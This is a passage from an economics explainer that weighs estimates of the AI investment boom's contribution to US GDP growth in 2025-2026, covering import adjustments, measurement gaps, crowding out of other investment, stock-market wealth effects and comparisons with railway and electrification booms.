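Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. Furman's very rough estimate was that this extra growth could have made up for about half of what the boom added. Total growth would then have been a little over 0.8% on Furman's figures, or about 1% using BEA's contribution figures.

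Workers and money that went into data centres could have gone elsewhere, as Platypus Economics also points out. There is some evidence of shortages among other builders. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. But that doesn't prove AI caused the decline. Baker also mentions the deportation of many workers, and doubts the common view that AI spending explains most of the recent rise in long-term interest rates.

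Subtracting the whole category also removes the ordinary equipment and software that companies would have bought anyway. The category contributed 0.24 points to growth in 2024. If that was its normal contribution, the unusual part in early 2025 was about 0.8 points rather than the full 1.05.

Subtracting technology investment from growth could understate the importance of the AI boom, because some consumer spending may also depend on it. Construction workers spend their wages, and households whose shares have gone up may spend more too. BEA counts this spending as consumption, so it stays in the total when an analyst takes out technology investment.

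Imports have the opposite effect. Without the boom, American companies would have invested less, but they would also have imported fewer servers and chips. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related investment and AI-related imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on GDP growth, according to Econbrowser.

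## What imports and measurement gaps do to the figures

The United States imports most of the servers in its data centres, and spending on imported equipment adds very little to American GDP. When economists subtract those imports, technology's estimated contribution to growth in the first half of 2025 falls by more than half, which leaves consumer spending clearly the larger contributor. But the official figures seem to miss some American production for the AI boom, so the lower estimate probably understates technology's contribution.

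### One server in the accounts

Suppose a company in Virginia pays $50,000 for a server from a factory in Mexico. The server is worth $44,000 when it crosses the border. An American distributor and a trucking firm keep $4,000 of the price, and American technicians charge the other $2,000 to install it. BEA adds $50,000 to investment and subtracts $44,000 as an import. GDP rises by $6,000, the value of the work done in the United States.

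Timing complicates the adjustment. If the server arrives in March and sits in a warehouse until May, BEA records a rise in inventories in the first quarter, which offsets the import. In the second quarter, fixed investment rises by $50,000 and inventories fall by $44,000. BEA's total is right in both quarters. But an analyst who subtracts computer imports from fixed investment without accounting for inventories gets −$44,000 in the first quarter and +$50,000 in the second. This error matters for early 2025 because, as Baker notes, Americans were stocking up on imports before new tariffs took effect.

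Households buy imported goods too. If a shop pays $500 for a Chinese sofa and sells it for $1,000, American GDP rises by only about $500. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives this example in a news article reposted by the blog Opinion Dominion (2026). Most published comparisons subtract imports from technology investment but not from consumer spending, so they overstate how much consumer spending adds to GDP.

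The size of that bias is hard to estimate because BEA doesn't separate imports for consumption from imports for investment. It is probably modest, since households spend most of their money on services such as rent and medical care. If imports had supplied a fifth of the increase in consumer spending in the first two quarters of 2025, the combined contribution of that spending to growth would have been about 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.1.

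### Estimates after subtracting imports

Carpinelli and colleagues, three economists at the Bank of Italy, start with BEA's category of information processing equipment and software and subtract imports of computers, peripherals and parts. These imports are equal to more than half of US investment in information processing equipment. In the first quarter of 2025 they grew at an annual rate of 236%, or about 35% in three months. More detailed trade data show that the dollar value of server imports, largely from Mexico and Vietnam, almost doubled in the first nine months of 2025 compared with the same period of 2024.

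The adjustment has its largest effect in that first quarter, when technology's contribution falls from 1.3 percentage points to about 0.3. Before the adjustment, this was the only one of the two quarters behind the original claim in which technology contributed more to growth than consumer spending. The table compares these results with later estimates, all in percentage points of annualized GDP growth.

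| Quarter | Estimate | Technology before imports | Technology after imports | Consumer spending, imports not subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | Carpinelli and colleagues | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2025, second | Carpinelli and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 2025, third | Carpinelli and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 2025, fourth | Federal Reserve staff | 0.75 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| 2025, fourth | TD Securities | 0.7 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
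| 2026, first | Federal Reserve staff | 1.18 | 0.73 | 1.1 |
| 2026, third | Menzie Chinn | about 1 or more | about 0 | more than 2.6 |

Consumer spending contributed more than technology in every row. The gap in the first quarter of 2025 is so small that accounting for stockpiled servers or imported consumer goods could reverse it. But over the half-year, consumers contributed more than twice as much as technology.

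The Federal Reserve figures come from Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), and Axios (2026) reported the numbers for individual quarters. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. Because some imported computers go to households, it uses capital goods' share of all trade in capital and consumer goods to scale down the trade figures.

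Axios published the figures in July 2026, but the fall from 0.75 points to 0.14 is for the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, net imports reduced the figure by 0.45 points, to 0.73. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives 0.63 for the same quarter, based on the same Federal Reserve work. The two sources probably used different releases of the GDP data, since Econbrowser reports GDP growth of 1.6% for the quarter and Axios reports 2.1%.

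TD Securities, an investment bank quoted in TMGM's *US GDP*, estimates that AI reduced growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 by about 0.6 points. Its investment figure almost matches the Federal Reserve economists' figure, but it subtracts 1.3 points for imports, while they subtract 0.61. TD's import figure includes semiconductors as well as computers, and many imported semiconductors end up in cars, appliances and factory stocks.

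A negative contribution to GDP is suspect. A company that buys an entirely foreign server and installs it at no cost adds nothing to GDP, but it can't reduce it. If the calculation gives a negative number, the analyst has subtracted imports that aren't part of the investment being counted, either because they are still in a warehouse or because they were used for something else.

Chinn, the economist who writes Econbrowser, also subtracts semiconductors. In *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), Chinn found that technology investment and AI-related imports had roughly cancelled out in recent quarters, except in the second quarter of 2026. They cancelled out again in the third quarter. According to Baker, total real imports grew at an annual rate of 19.7% that quarter, mostly because of chips and related products. But Chinn notes that the calculation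 leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. Americans do most of that work, so AI's total contribution was probably above zero.

Other economists express the result as a share of growth. The research firm MRB Partners estimated that AI-related spending accounted for about 40% of growth in 2025 before subtracting imports and 20% to 25% afterwards, according to Ramesh (2026). Carpinelli and colleagues estimate about 20% for the first nine months of that year. Goldman Sachs economists argued that imports had offset all AI investment in 2025. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* describes this view as perhaps the consensus among the better informed, but calls it incomplete.

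Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* gives the highest import-adjusted share. It compares the second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier. Computers and software accounted for 44% of growth over that year. Adding data-centre construction and subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors gives 36%. Knightley lowers this to about a third because some of the software and office computers have nothing to do with AI.

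### What the official figures may miss

Subtracting imports gives the right answer only if BEA has also recorded the matching investment and exports. There are several reasons to doubt that it has.

BEA may treat some AI chips as intermediate inputs, which are things a business uses up in making something else. When a bakery buys flour, for example, BEA doesn't count the flour separately because the price of the bread already includes it. The same applies to chips bought by a factory that sells finished servers. But if a cloud company buys chips and builds its own servers, nobody sells the servers, so the chips should count as investment. If BEA classes these chips as inputs when they are imported, it subtracts them from GDP as imports without having added them as investment.

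Goldman Sachs thinks this mistake is large. In September 2025 the bank estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion (Fortune, 2025). That is about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, compared with 0.1 in the official figures. Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* reports that Goldman attributes the $115 billion gap to the treatment of semiconductors. The bank's two positions are therefore compatible, because AI can add almost nothing to measured GDP and still add something to actual production.

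Matthew Klein, who writes The Overshoot, reached a similar amount by looking at the buyers. He estimated that American GDP in the second quarter of 2025 would have been about 0.4% higher if official investment had fully included the capex of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. On a GDP of about $30 trillion, that is roughly $120 billion a year. If BEA added a missing purchase of an imported server, GDP would rise by the server's full price, because customs records already count the server as an import.

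Official investment in computers and peripheral equipment was $271 billion in 2025, according to FRED. The eight large technology companies that Carpinelli and colleagues track spent more than that on capex in the first three quarters alone. Much of the difference is spending that the official figure rightly excludes, because it went abroad or to other types of asset. Microsoft planned to spend more than half of its $80 billion AI data-centre budget for fiscal 2025 in the United States and the rest in other countries. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to Soto and colleagues. Without a breakdown by country and type of asset, nobody outside the companies can say how much American investment BEA has missed.

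The profits of American chip designers are a better-documented gap. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) explains it with an invented example:

1. Nvidia designs a chip in the United States and pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make it.
2. Nvidia sells the chip, which is still abroad, to a foreign server maker for $40,000.
3. The server maker puts it in a server and charges an American data-centre owner $50,000 for it.

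Nvidia has added $30,000 of the chip's value, and foreign companies have added $20,000. BEA records $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, so GDP doesn't change. GDP should rise by $30,000, but BEA records no export of goods, because the chip never left an American port, and no export of intellectual property, because nobody paid Nvidia separately for the design. Apple's iPhones mostly avoid this problem because Apple imports the phone at the price it paid the manufacturer and adds its markup afterwards, inside the United States.

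Epoch AI estimates that BEA has recently understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The estimate uses the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a rough measure of the missing value. International guidelines call for countries to count such sales as exports, but BEA told Epoch AI that customs documents don't cover them. BEA also decided against counting them as exports about a decade ago, after critics objected that this would treat foreign factory work as American exports.

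Adding 0.3 points to the Federal Reserve economists' figure for the first quarter of 2026 would raise technology's figure to about 1.0, almost level with consumer spending. In the previous quarter, technology would still be far behind, at about 0.4 against 1.3 for consumer spending. This correction overstates American AI investment, because some of Nvidia's profit comes from chips in data centres abroad.

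Gross domestic income (GDI) provides a partial check on Epoch AI's argument. BEA calculates it by adding up wages, profits and taxes, and in theory it should equal GDP. GDI does include Nvidia's profits. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 4.4%, against 4.3% for GDP. Epoch AI's argument predicts a difference in this direction, but the gap is too small to prove much because GDI has its own errors, for example from income that people hide from the tax authorities.

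Companies also create assets for themselves that BEA measures poorly. Brookings, a think tank, argues that generative AI often takes the form of intangible capital, meaning assets with no physical form, which firms may build in-house. BEA values in-house software largely by programmers' pay, so if AI tools let the same ten programmers write twice as much, the dollar value in the accounts doesn't change. If a company spends months reorganising its customer service around a chatbot, the accounts may record only the software as investment. There is no reliable estimate of how much this work is worth.

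These gaps overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The servers Klein identifies as missing contain the chips Goldman identifies as misclassified, and the price of those chips includes the Nvidia profits in Epoch AI's calculation.

### Rising computer prices

Computer prices are now rising after decades of decline, so real investment in computers grows more slowly than spending. BEA tries to hold quality constant when it measures these prices. If a new server costs 10% more than last year's model but does 30% more work, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 15%.

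Part of the recent rise in computer prices reflects shortages. Knightley attributes the jump in chip prices to strong demand and limited supply. Yet Soto and colleagues show that the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing has fallen steeply in recent years. Both can be true, because BEA's category also covers ordinary office computers and because servers need scarce memory as well as AI chips. BEA's indexes may also miss some of the improvement in AI chips, as Carpinelli and colleagues warn. Real investment would then be growing faster than the official figures show.

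For imported equipment, such an error mostly drops out of GDP. If BEA understates real investment in foreign servers by $10 billion and applies the same prices to imports, it understates real imports by $10 billion too. The errors no longer cancel when the price indexes for investment and imports differ. Suppose companies import $100 billion of servers in one year and $120 billion in the next, and install all of them. If the investment index rises by 5% and the import index by 12%, real investment increases to $114 billion but real imports increase to only $107 billion. GDP then appears to have grown by $7 billion, although Americans produced nothing extra.

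Something like this may be happening. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) reports that over the year to mid-2026, relative to software prices, import prices for computers rose about 15% and prices for investment in information equipment rose about 8%. The equipment category is broader, so the comparison isn't exact. Knightley's high estimate also depends on the choice of price index. It adjusts imports with an index for electronic components, and the faster that index rises, the smaller the real increase in imports that Knightley subtracts.

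Consumer spending is also difficult to adjust for price changes. In its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), BEA announced that it would measure real spending on portfolio management using employment in that industry instead of fees adjusted by a price index. It also planned a new price index for consumer software that includes the prices of hosting services. Changes like these can alter consumers' measured contribution to growth even when households spend the same amount.

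Better price indexes would still not capture everything that AI produces. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion a year, according to a summary by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), and notes that more efficient chips have let each dollar buy more computing. GDP in current dollars includes the $250 billion, however much computing it buys. Real GDP can reflect the improvement when the computing goes to a final buyer. When another business uses it as an input, a better price index raises the real output of the computing industry but lowers the real value added by its customers, so real GDP does not change.

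### Where AI services enter GDP

An imported server adds little to GDP when a company installs it, but it can add much more once the company sells what the server produces. Carpinelli and colleagues describe several ways those sales enter GDP. A personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption. If the Department of Defense runs its models on Microsoft's cloud, the cost counts as government spending. If a foreign firm rents computing from a Google data centre in the United States, BEA records an export.

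Training a model counts as investment in research and development if the company records it that way, but companies may often not do so. Goldman Sachs economists wrote in March 2025 that cloud services used to train AI models mostly end up as intermediate inputs (reproduced in Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs*, 2025). An AI developer that rents $1 billion of computing for a training run could therefore add $1 billion to investment or nothing, depending on how it records the expense.

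An AI service that a business buys for ordinary use is always an intermediate input. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for an AI service that processes claims, and its premiums stay the same. The AI company's value added rises by up to $1 million and the insurer's falls by $1 million, so the fee adds nothing to GDP. GDP rises only if the insurer sells more insurance, or if the employees who used to process claims produce something else.

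Households pay for very little AI directly, and free chatbots add nothing to measured consumer spending. Customer data from two banks, cited by Knightley, suggest that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. With about 135 million households, that is at most $1.5 billion a year, or less than 0.01% of consumer spending. The bank data may miss some payments, such as those made through app stores, but even ten times that amount would be a tiny share of consumption.

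Exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, are larger. They reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11% more than a year earlier. Knightley describes a figure of about $22 billion for the second quarter of 2026 as annualised, but it is almost certainly the quarterly amount. Both figures include many services unrelated to AI.

Another way to calculate GDP is to add up the value that each industry produces, including AI services and data centre construction. Carpinelli and colleagues apply this method to computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. Together these industries contributed about 0.5 points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than the 0.3 and 0.6 points that technology investment contributed after subtracting imports. The industry figures are too broad to isolate AI because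 they include every company that makes electronics or installs office networks.

The accounts have no AI category, so BEA's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* uses industry figures to estimate AI's impact indirectly. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), three BEA economists, write that most research has looked at how people use AI and that little is known about how it is produced. BEA planned to release experimental statistics in 2026 on the size of what it now calls the "SI economy" (SI stands for super intelligence).

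## How concentrated investment has become and how consumers depend on it

AI spending is small compared with consumer spending, but it makes up a large part of American business investment and most of the recent increase in that investment. Consumer spending also depends partly on the AI boom, because rising technology stocks have made many households richer and they spend some of the gain.

### Technology's share of business investment

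American businesses invested at an annual rate of $4,485 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Nonresidential Fixed Investment* (2026). That total covers buildings, equipment, software and research, but not housing. Technology (information processing equipment and software) made up 35% of it, up from 32% a year earlier, and accounted for 72% of the year's increase in total investment.

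| Billions of dollars, annual rate | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 223 | 384 | 161 | 46% |
| Other technology equipment and software | 1,088 | 1,178 | 90 | 26% |
| All other business investment | 2,827 | 2,923 | 96 | 28% |
| Total | 4,138 | 4,485 | 347 | 100% |

Computers made up only 5% of business investment in early 2025 but almost half of its increase over the following year. Investment outside the technology category rose by 3.4%, probably entirely because of higher prices. Knightley found that business investment other than computers and software was lower than a year earlier in each of the six quarters from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026.

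Much of the technology category's 35% share is ordinary software. Goldman Sachs estimates American AI investment in 2026 at $581 billion, only about 13% of business investment at the first-quarter rate.

AI has so far changed what the country invests in more than how much it invests. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that total private investment, including housing, has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018. That may be about to change, since business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to Rainey's report on BEA's first estimate.

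### The largest companies' share

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $376 billion on capex in 2025. Richard de Chazal of the investment bank William Blair puts that at 28% of all capex by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. The four spent an average of $94 billion each, compared with an average of about $2 billion for the other companies in the index.

Capex by these four companies and Oracle was $200 billion in 2024, and forecasters expect it to approach $1 trillion by 2027. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, calculates that the 2027 figure would be around 20% of total American private investment, which is about $5.5 trillion, according to Horwich. That share is probably too high, because the companies spend some of the money in other countries and total investment will have grown by 2027. If three-quarters of the $1 trillion went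 to American sites and total investment had risen by 5%, the share would be 13%.

Even 13% is a large share for five companies. When thousands of firms decide separately how much to invest, some expand while others cut back, and the total changes slowly. The five largest data-centre owners compete for the same customers and respond to the same news about AI, so they are more likely to raise or cut their spending together.

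### What happened to other investment

The contrast between AI and other investment was sharpest in the fourth quarter of 2025. Investment in computers and communications equipment rose by 61% and investment in all other equipment fell by 17%, according to figures Edwards reported from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics. These are almost certainly annual rates, so investment in other equipment fell by about 4.5% in the quarter itself. Pantheon's Oliver Allen called the decline "worryingly broad-based". Total business investment still rose at a rate of 2.6%.

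Business construction shrank too. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment in new structures* (2026) shows that it fell in every quarter of 2025 and by almost 6% over the year. Those figures include data centres, which companies were building faster than before, so other business construction fell by more than 6%. By August 2026, construction spending was still growing only for data centres and power generation, according to Knightley.

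Housing has done badly for most of the same period. Residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 2.8% in the second, and Baker counts declines in six of the last seven quarters. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects builders to start 1.32 million homes in 2026, the fewest since 2019.

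Equipment investment has strengthened since the end of 2025. Lichtenberg reports that investment in industrial equipment grew at a rate of 24.7% in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that growth may be due to AI, because BEA's industrial category includes transformers and other electrical gear that data centres need. One strong quarter hasn't made up for the earlier weakness, though. Baker notes that real spending on equipment unrelated to computing has barely risen in two years.

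In Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026), Menzie Chinn removes information equipment, software, data centres and power structures from real business investment and finds that the remainder was still below its recent peak in the third quarter of 2026. The quarterly path is approximate because Chinn had only annual figures for data centres and power structures and drew straight lines between them.

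### Whether AI crowded out other investment

Crowding out occurs when one group of buyers pushes up the price of something scarce and other buyers have to do without. Neil Dutta, whose firm made the original claim about AI and consumer spending, warned of it within weeks. Ma reported that Dutta thought data centres could raise electricity prices, compete with homebuilders and keep interest rates high. Baker makes a similar case but puts more weight on shortages of workers and computer chips than on interest rates.

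The steady share of private investment in GDP doesn't show whether AI displaced other investment. The share would have stayed flat if AI had taken resources from other projects one for one, but also if other investment had fallen for unrelated reasons just as AI spending rose sharply.

**Credit.** Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers, which can raise interest rates for everyone. The rate on ten-year US government bonds, which strongly influences mortgage rates, rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker doubts that AI spending explains most of the rise and thinks investors may have come to expect higher rates from the Federal Reserve.

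In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Robin Brooks (2026) attributes the rise in long-term interest rates to government debt. AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026, partly because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. Brooks reports that long-term rates hardly moved, though they should have fallen too if AI borrowing had been pushing them up. One week is weak evidence, since other news may have pushed rates up and the companies hadn't yet cut their investment plans. Brooks's comparison with the past is more persuasive. In the early 2000s, companies' spending exceeded their savings by far more than it does now, while today's government deficits are large by historical standards.

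Dutta argues that investors reward companies for announcing more AI spending, share prices rise, and the Federal Reserve then has to keep interest rates higher than it otherwise would to restrain demand. This argument doesn't depend on borrowing. It is plausible, and McKay also thinks AI has so far added more to demand than to the economy's capacity. But the Federal Reserve has other reasons to keep rates high. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Brown, and fuel prices had risen steeply.

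High interest rates, whatever their cause, affect AI investment less than other kinds. Chinn explains why in Econbrowser's *The Marginal Efficiency of Investment Equation Interpreted in 2024-26* (2026), using a textbook equation. In it, investment rises with income and falls with interest rates, and a constant stands for everything else, including the profits companies expect from new equipment. Hopes for AI raised the constant, so companies bought more computers and software even though rates were high. Other business investment did not benefit from these hopes and shrank as a share of GDP.

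**Workers.** Data centres need electricians and builders, and Baker's reports of shortages suggest that data centres have delayed some other projects. But a labour shortage is a poor explanation for weak housing. It would leave builders with more customers than they could serve, yet their trade association's index of buyer traffic fell in October to its lowest in almost 15 years, as Lichtenberg reports. The main problem seems to be that people can't afford the homes. The average 30-year mortgage rate was 7.32%, and house prices had soared after the pandemic. Rainey writes that data centres "squeezed out home building", but offers no evidence except that one rose while the other fell.

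The recent jump in interest rates can't explain most of the housing decline either. Baker notes that mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point over the year, but mostly in the last two months. Housing investment had already been falling since early 2025. The latest increase will reduce housing investment mostly in later quarters. Goldman Sachs expects housing investment to fall at a 5% rate in the fourth quarter of 2026 while business investment rises at 8.2%.

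The evidence of crowding out is much better for chips, because the price increases are easy to trace to AI. In June 2026 Apple raised prices across its computers and tablets, including a 25% increase for the iPad Air, and blamed the cost of memory and storage. Horwich reports that Nintendo gave the same reason for raising the price of its Switch 2 console. Businesses that need ordinary computers face the same shortage. But the shortage can explain only a small part of the 17% fall in other equipment investment, which includes trucks and farm machinery.

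**Electricity.** Some data centres could use more power than the city of Pittsburgh, and Ma reports that utility bills were rising substantially in parts of the Midwest and Southeast. Steelmakers also blame data centres for their higher power costs. Dutta was mainly concerned about households, which have less to spend on other things when their electricity bills rise. AI investment can therefore weaken the consumer spending it is compared with.

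Other investment also had reasons to fall that were unrelated to AI. Companies built unusually many factories in 2022 and 2023, helped by the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing and research. CEPR, the think tank that Baker co-founded, notes that factory construction has declined since then. Finishing those factories should have freed construction workers for other projects, including data centres.

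Tariffs may also have contributed. They raise the price of imported machinery, and companies unsure about future tariffs may delay buying it. Some businesses bought equipment early in 2025 to avoid the tariffs, which would have reduced purchases later in the year. It is unclear how much of the fall in late 2025 this explains.

The timing suggests that neither tariffs nor AI started the decline. Business investment outside computers and software was already lower than a year earlier in the last quarter of 2024, before the 2025 tariffs. Businesses were then buying computers at a rate of $186 billion a year, according to FRED, less than half the rate in mid-2026. High interest rates and the end of the factory boom better fit when the decline began. AI probably made it worse later, especially for anyone who needed memory chips or an electrician near a large data-centre site.

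### How AI shares raise consumer spending

People whose shares rise in value tend to spend more, even if they don't sell any. Economists call this the wealth effect, and usually express it as the number of extra cents spent per year for each dollar of gain. The AI boom therefore adds to both sides of the comparison, because companies buy servers and their shareholders spend more on things like restaurant meals.

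Pantheon estimates that American households' holdings of the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) gained $3.8 trillion in 2025. Suppose households spend two cents a year for each dollar of that gain:

1. Consumer spending rises by $76 billion a year.
2. Households were spending about $20,350 billion a year at the end of 2024, so this is an increase of nearly 0.4%.
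3. Consumer spending is about 68% of GDP, so GDP growth for the year is about 0.25 percentage points higher.
4. If the shares then stay at their new price for another year, spending remains $76 billion higher but the wealth effect adds nothing further to growth.

Share prices therefore have to keep rising for the wealth effect to keep adding to growth.

The answer depends heavily on how many cents of each extra dollar of wealth people spend. Knightley assumes 1.5 cents, which gives $57 billion a year in extra spending. McKay's figure of three cents gives $114 billion. Knightley chose a low number because most of the gains go to people who spend little of them. A 2025 Federal Reserve paper that Knightley cites estimates that the highest-income fifth of households spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while the rest spend about 7.5 cents.

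The wealthiest 10% of households own almost 90% of shares and mutual funds, according to Horwich. If the top fifth by income received 90% of the gain, each dollar of the total gain would raise their spending by 0.72 cents and everyone else's by 0.75 cents. Together that is 1.47 cents, close to Knightley's 1.5 cents.

On those figures, richer households receive nine-tenths of the gain but do only about half of the extra spending. The spending is less concentrated among the rich than most accounts suggest. Allen, Baker and Knightley all describe high-income households as the main source of recent growth in consumption. They may still be right, because the Federal Reserve estimates cover all kinds of wealth, not just shares. A middle-income family usually has much of its wealth in its house or retirement account, and may not spend an extra 7.5 cents for each dollar it gains when share prices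 rise.

Wage growth alone can't explain the recent growth in consumer spending. Baker calculates that total wages rose by only 0.6% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real consumer spending rose by nearly 3%. The BEA doesn't count gains on shares as income, so when people spend more because of those gains, the official saving rate falls. According to Brown, it was down to 3.6% in September.

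Families may also be saving less because fuel and food cost more, so a low saving rate doesn't prove that share prices are responsible. Goldman Sachs attributes part of the year's consumer spending to a fiscal stimulus that has since faded. Some of the fastest growth in spending was on purchases that have little to do with share prices. Real spending on prescription drugs and other pharmaceuticals rose at a 12.2% annual rate in the third quarter. Restaurant spending, which grew at 8.8%, fits the wealth effect better.

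### Two estimates that AI accounts for a third of growth

Pantheon and ING both estimated in 2026 that AI was responsible for about a third of American economic growth, but they counted different things. Pantheon's estimate, which appears in Edwards (2026), *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*, combines investment with the wealth effect. ING's estimate covers investment alone, and ING's Knightley calculates the wealth effect separately.

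| | Pantheon | ING |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | Year to the second quarter of 2026 |
| GDP growth over the period | 2.2% | about 2.3% |
| AI investment | nearly a fifth of growth, or about 0.4 points | about a third of growth, or about 0.8 points |
| Wealth effect | 0.3 points | 0.44 points |
| What the published third includes | Investment and wealth effect | Investment only |
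| Both parts together | about a third of growth | about half of growth |

The ING growth rate, the conversions of investment shares into points and ING's combined total are calculated from the published figures. If Knightley had added the two parts, as Pantheon did, the headline would have been that AI accounts for half of growth.

Part of the difference is real, because investment in computers rose sharply between the two periods. The rest comes from definitions, which also change ING's own results a great deal. Under its broadest measure, which includes all information processing equipment and doesn't subtract imports, investment would account for 50% of growth.

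ING's figure for the wealth effect also covers far more wealth than Pantheon's. Knightley starts with the $33 trillion increase in all households' financial assets since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which includes money people saved and gains on shares with no connection to AI. Pantheon counts only seven companies, although two of them, Apple and Tesla, make much of their money from phones and cars.

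Knightley multiplies the $33 trillion by 1.5 cents to get roughly $500 billion of extra spending, then spreads it evenly over the period, which gives $144 billion a year. This assumes households spend the 1.5 cents only once. Economists more often assume they spend it every year for as long as they stay richer. On that assumption, consumer spending would have been about $500 billion a year higher by mid-2026, or more than 2% of the total. The average contribution to annual growth would still be a little under half a percentage point, because the $500 billion built up over three and a half years.

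Both estimates of the wealth effect probably overstate its contribution to GDP, because households spend some of the extra money on imported goods. The investment figures from the two banks and Pantheon do not allow for crowding out. Applying Furman's rough guess of one half to ING's estimate would reduce investment's share of growth from a third to about a sixth.

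## What earlier investment booms show

Large investment booms often end badly, but their size relative to GDP is a poor guide to how badly. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, compared AI with six earlier booms for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The sharpest slowdown in growth followed the American technology boom of the 1990s, even though Australia's mining boom and Japan's commercial property boom were each more than twice as large relative to GDP.

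Older booms are harder to compare because published estimates for the same boom can differ by a factor of two or more, depending on what they include and whether they are for the peak year or an average.

### Railways in Britain and the United States

Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s was probably the largest technology boom relative to the size of the economy. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied it, estimates that railway companies' capital spending was close to 7% of GDP in 1847, the peak year. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Spending kept rising for two years after shares began to fall, because investors had bought many of the shares in instalments and still owed the companies money. A credit crisis and disappointing profits ended the boom. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament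 had approved, but the network nearly tripled between 1844 and 1850, and much of it is still in use.

The United States had three railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026). Ahamed, a historian of finance, estimates that spending on railway construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s. It peaked at nearly 5% in the early 1870s, when companies were spending $400 million a year. They raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, on which they owed interest even when revenue fell.

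The railway network doubled to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Many of the new lines duplicated existing ones or crossed thinly populated country, and by the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends. European investors, who had supplied much of the money, lost interest after the Franco-Prussian War. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a line to the Pacific but had found only $14 million by early 1873, so he began lending the railway his depositors' money.

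In September 1873 New York's largest banks stopped lending to Cooke's bank, and it closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest. The crash delayed the railway network's growth by about five years, but railways remained central to the American economy for half a century.

### Electrification

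Estimates of investment in electrification vary the most. Goldman Sachs has said that the investment booms in electricity and personal computers reached up to 2% of GDP. The March draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) put electrification at an average of 1.1% between 1905 and 1925. By the autumn the figure was about 0.5%, Xu Chao reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A peak of 2% is compatible with a 20-year average of 1.1%, but it is harder to reconcile with 0.5% unless the lower figure excludes items such as the electric motors that factories bought.

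The electric utility boom ended with the stock-market crash of 1929 and the Depression. Losses were heaviest among holding companies, which controlled chains of local utilities through several layers of borrowing. Samuel Insull's group collapsed in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of small investors lost money. Congress broke up the holding companies in 1935, and the federal government then financed power stations and lines in regions that private utilities had decided not to serve, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The existing grid stayed in service. Because the whole economy collapsed at once, it is hard to separate the effects of overbuilding from those of the Depression.

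### Telecoms and computing in the 1990s

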